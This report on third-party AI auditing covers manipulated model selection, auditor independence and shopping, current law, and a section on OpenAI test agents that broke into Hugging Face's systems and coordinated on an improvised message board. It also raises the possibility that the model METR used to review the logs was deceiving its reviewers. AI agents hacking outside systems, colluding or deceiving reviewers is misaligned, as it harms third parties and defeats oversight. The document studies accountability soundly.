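Even an auditor with the training data and the code can miss a manipulated choice of model. Many models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this. In hard manipulation, a company trains a model and then edits its parameters to change particular decisions. In soft manipulation, it trains many plausible models and keeps the one whose results suit it best. The table shows which of these an auditor would catch, assuming the company describes its methods vaguely but doesn't falsify anything.

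| The auditor receives | Edited model | Hand-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | passes | passes |
| Also the chance to query the model | passes | passes |
| Also the training data and code | caught | passes |
| Also a plan registered in advance | caught | caught |

An auditor who has the data and code can retrain the model and compare the result with the company's version, which won't match if the company edited it. This check can't detect whether the company trained several models and hand-picked one, because the chosen model came from the same code and data and will match exactly, and the files don't show which models the company discarded.

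Chou and colleagues measured how much room this leaves by training between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four public datasets. They kept the models whose error score was no more than 1% worse than the best score from an ordinary search. For 38.4% of defendants in the COMPAS data and 48.5% of applicants in a German credit dataset, at least one of these models reversed the decision. The figure was 12.8% for a set of home-equity loans and 4.6% for the Adult income data. When they also checked several other measures, including a fairness ratio, the COMPAS figure fell to 22.9% and the German one to 35.0%.

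A company couldn't reverse all of these decisions at once, since different people may need different models. The method is most useful to someone who cares about a single case, such as a lender in a dispute with one customer. But the choice of model can also change overall figures. An ordinary model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change, and equally accurate alternatives gave estimates from −11% to 48%.

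Searching for a model that does well on a second measure can be legitimate. If a lender tries 2,000 models and finds one that is just as accurate and treats two groups more equally, its customers benefit, as long as the improvement also appears in new data. The search misleads a deployer when the chosen model did better on the test sample only by chance.

Preregistration means the company commits to its search plan before it starts. The plan needs to specify which models the company will try and how it will choose the winner, or the company can still choose freely afterwards. The company could also run the search privately and then register a plan that leads to its preferred model, so it should register before it has the data that decide the result. Chou and colleagues recommend preregistration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. For products that change constantly, they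 suggest keeping dated versions, so that anyone who contests a decision can have it assessed using the version of the model that made it.

An AAL-3 auditor with complete experiment logs might see the discarded models even if no plan was registered. Compute accounting probably wouldn't help, because training a few thousand models of this size uses very little computing power.

### Paying and choosing the auditor

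Access does little good if the auditor is reluctant to report what they find. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment must never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still want the company to hire them again. Other professions treat it as a warning sign when 10% or 15% of a firm's fees come from one client. There are so few frontier AI companies that auditors who specialise in them might need a higher threshold.

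A better solution may be for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. An insurer has a reason to want an accurate report, because it loses money if the auditor understates a risk. A regulator could also pay auditors from a fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

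Even if every auditor is honest, a company can mislead the public through auditor shopping, which means hiring several auditors and publishing only the best report. Suppose a borderline model has a 30% chance of passing with any one auditor. With three auditors, the chance of at least one pass rises to 66%, assuming their verdicts are independent. Standard contracts can set minimum access and reporting duties for everyone, but to prevent auditor shopping they would also have to require the company to disclose every audit it commissions.

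Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies. Because experts are scarce, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. Companies could correct factual errors at set points, and the auditor would keep a record of their objections. Such a record would have included Evolv's requests to change the report on its scanner. An oversight body could inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation, as the US does with accountants who audit public companies.

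One objection to these requirements is that a small startup might drop a product rather than pay for an AAL-1 audit. This is a good reason to limit them to the companies with the most advanced models. Companies also worry about leaks, especially if the same auditor works for their rivals. Firms planning a merger have a similar problem and handle it by letting a separate team read the documents in a controlled room. The risk of leaks is therefore a better reason to handle information carefully than to refuse auditors access.

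Industry capture of auditors is harder to solve. In January 2026, probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety tests of frontier AI. These testers need the companies' cooperation to do their jobs, whoever pays them. An oversight body could also come under the industry's influence, and Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing.

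### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR published the terms of the analysis in detail in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

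Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions about what the agents had done and why, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

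METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR says in a footnote that it knew a report like this might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but this is the kind of pressure that Brundage and colleagues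 warn about, and it arose without any payment.

METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough evidence. The agents had left each other tens of thousands of messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI first supplied records of about 285 agents' runs, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR picked messages from the board at random and looked for their authors in those records. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 records, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search much like one METR had proposed. With these, METR could account for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The researchers would have missed most of the agents involved if they had left after the planned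 two days.

The records were so long that METR had to use an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no deception in its output but couldn't rule it out, so the review partly depended on a model built by the company being audited.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes METR and Redwood's work as "an independent investigation of model alignment issues". It states that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR didn't check that claim and hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, but a reader could easily assume that one report confirms the other.

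OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that it never meant to release. Even a thorough audit of its public products would have missed that model. This supports Brundage and colleagues' argument for auditing whole companies.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that US investigators have after a plane crash. Unlike those investigators, METR needed an invitation. If it had refused the terms, there might have been no outside review.

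### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act's testing rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and even then most providers will assess themselves if they choose to. General-purpose models come under separate rules, with a voluntary code of practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the code must get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

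California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety policies but doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, partly because the law's definition covers dangerous model behaviour only outside an evaluation.

Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the auditors must report a version of the disparate impact ratio. Chou and colleagues included that ratio in their stricter check, but hand-picked models could still reverse many individual decisions. They also reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidelines and standards in fields such as insurance, credit and criminal justice. The rules in every field required some documentation, and in most fields they allowed a regulator or court to demand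 data or code, but none required companies to register their plans in advance.

At the federal level, outside testing of frontier models is voluntary. NIST's CAISI relies on agreements with developers (Tech Policy Press, *The White House wants to vet AI models*). TNW reports that a plan for a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one. The White House finished its framework for these reviews in the summer but decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). While the framework stays secret, customers can't tell what standard a reviewed model met.

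The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), it would set up licensed Independent Verification Organizations so that companies no longer assess their own work. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
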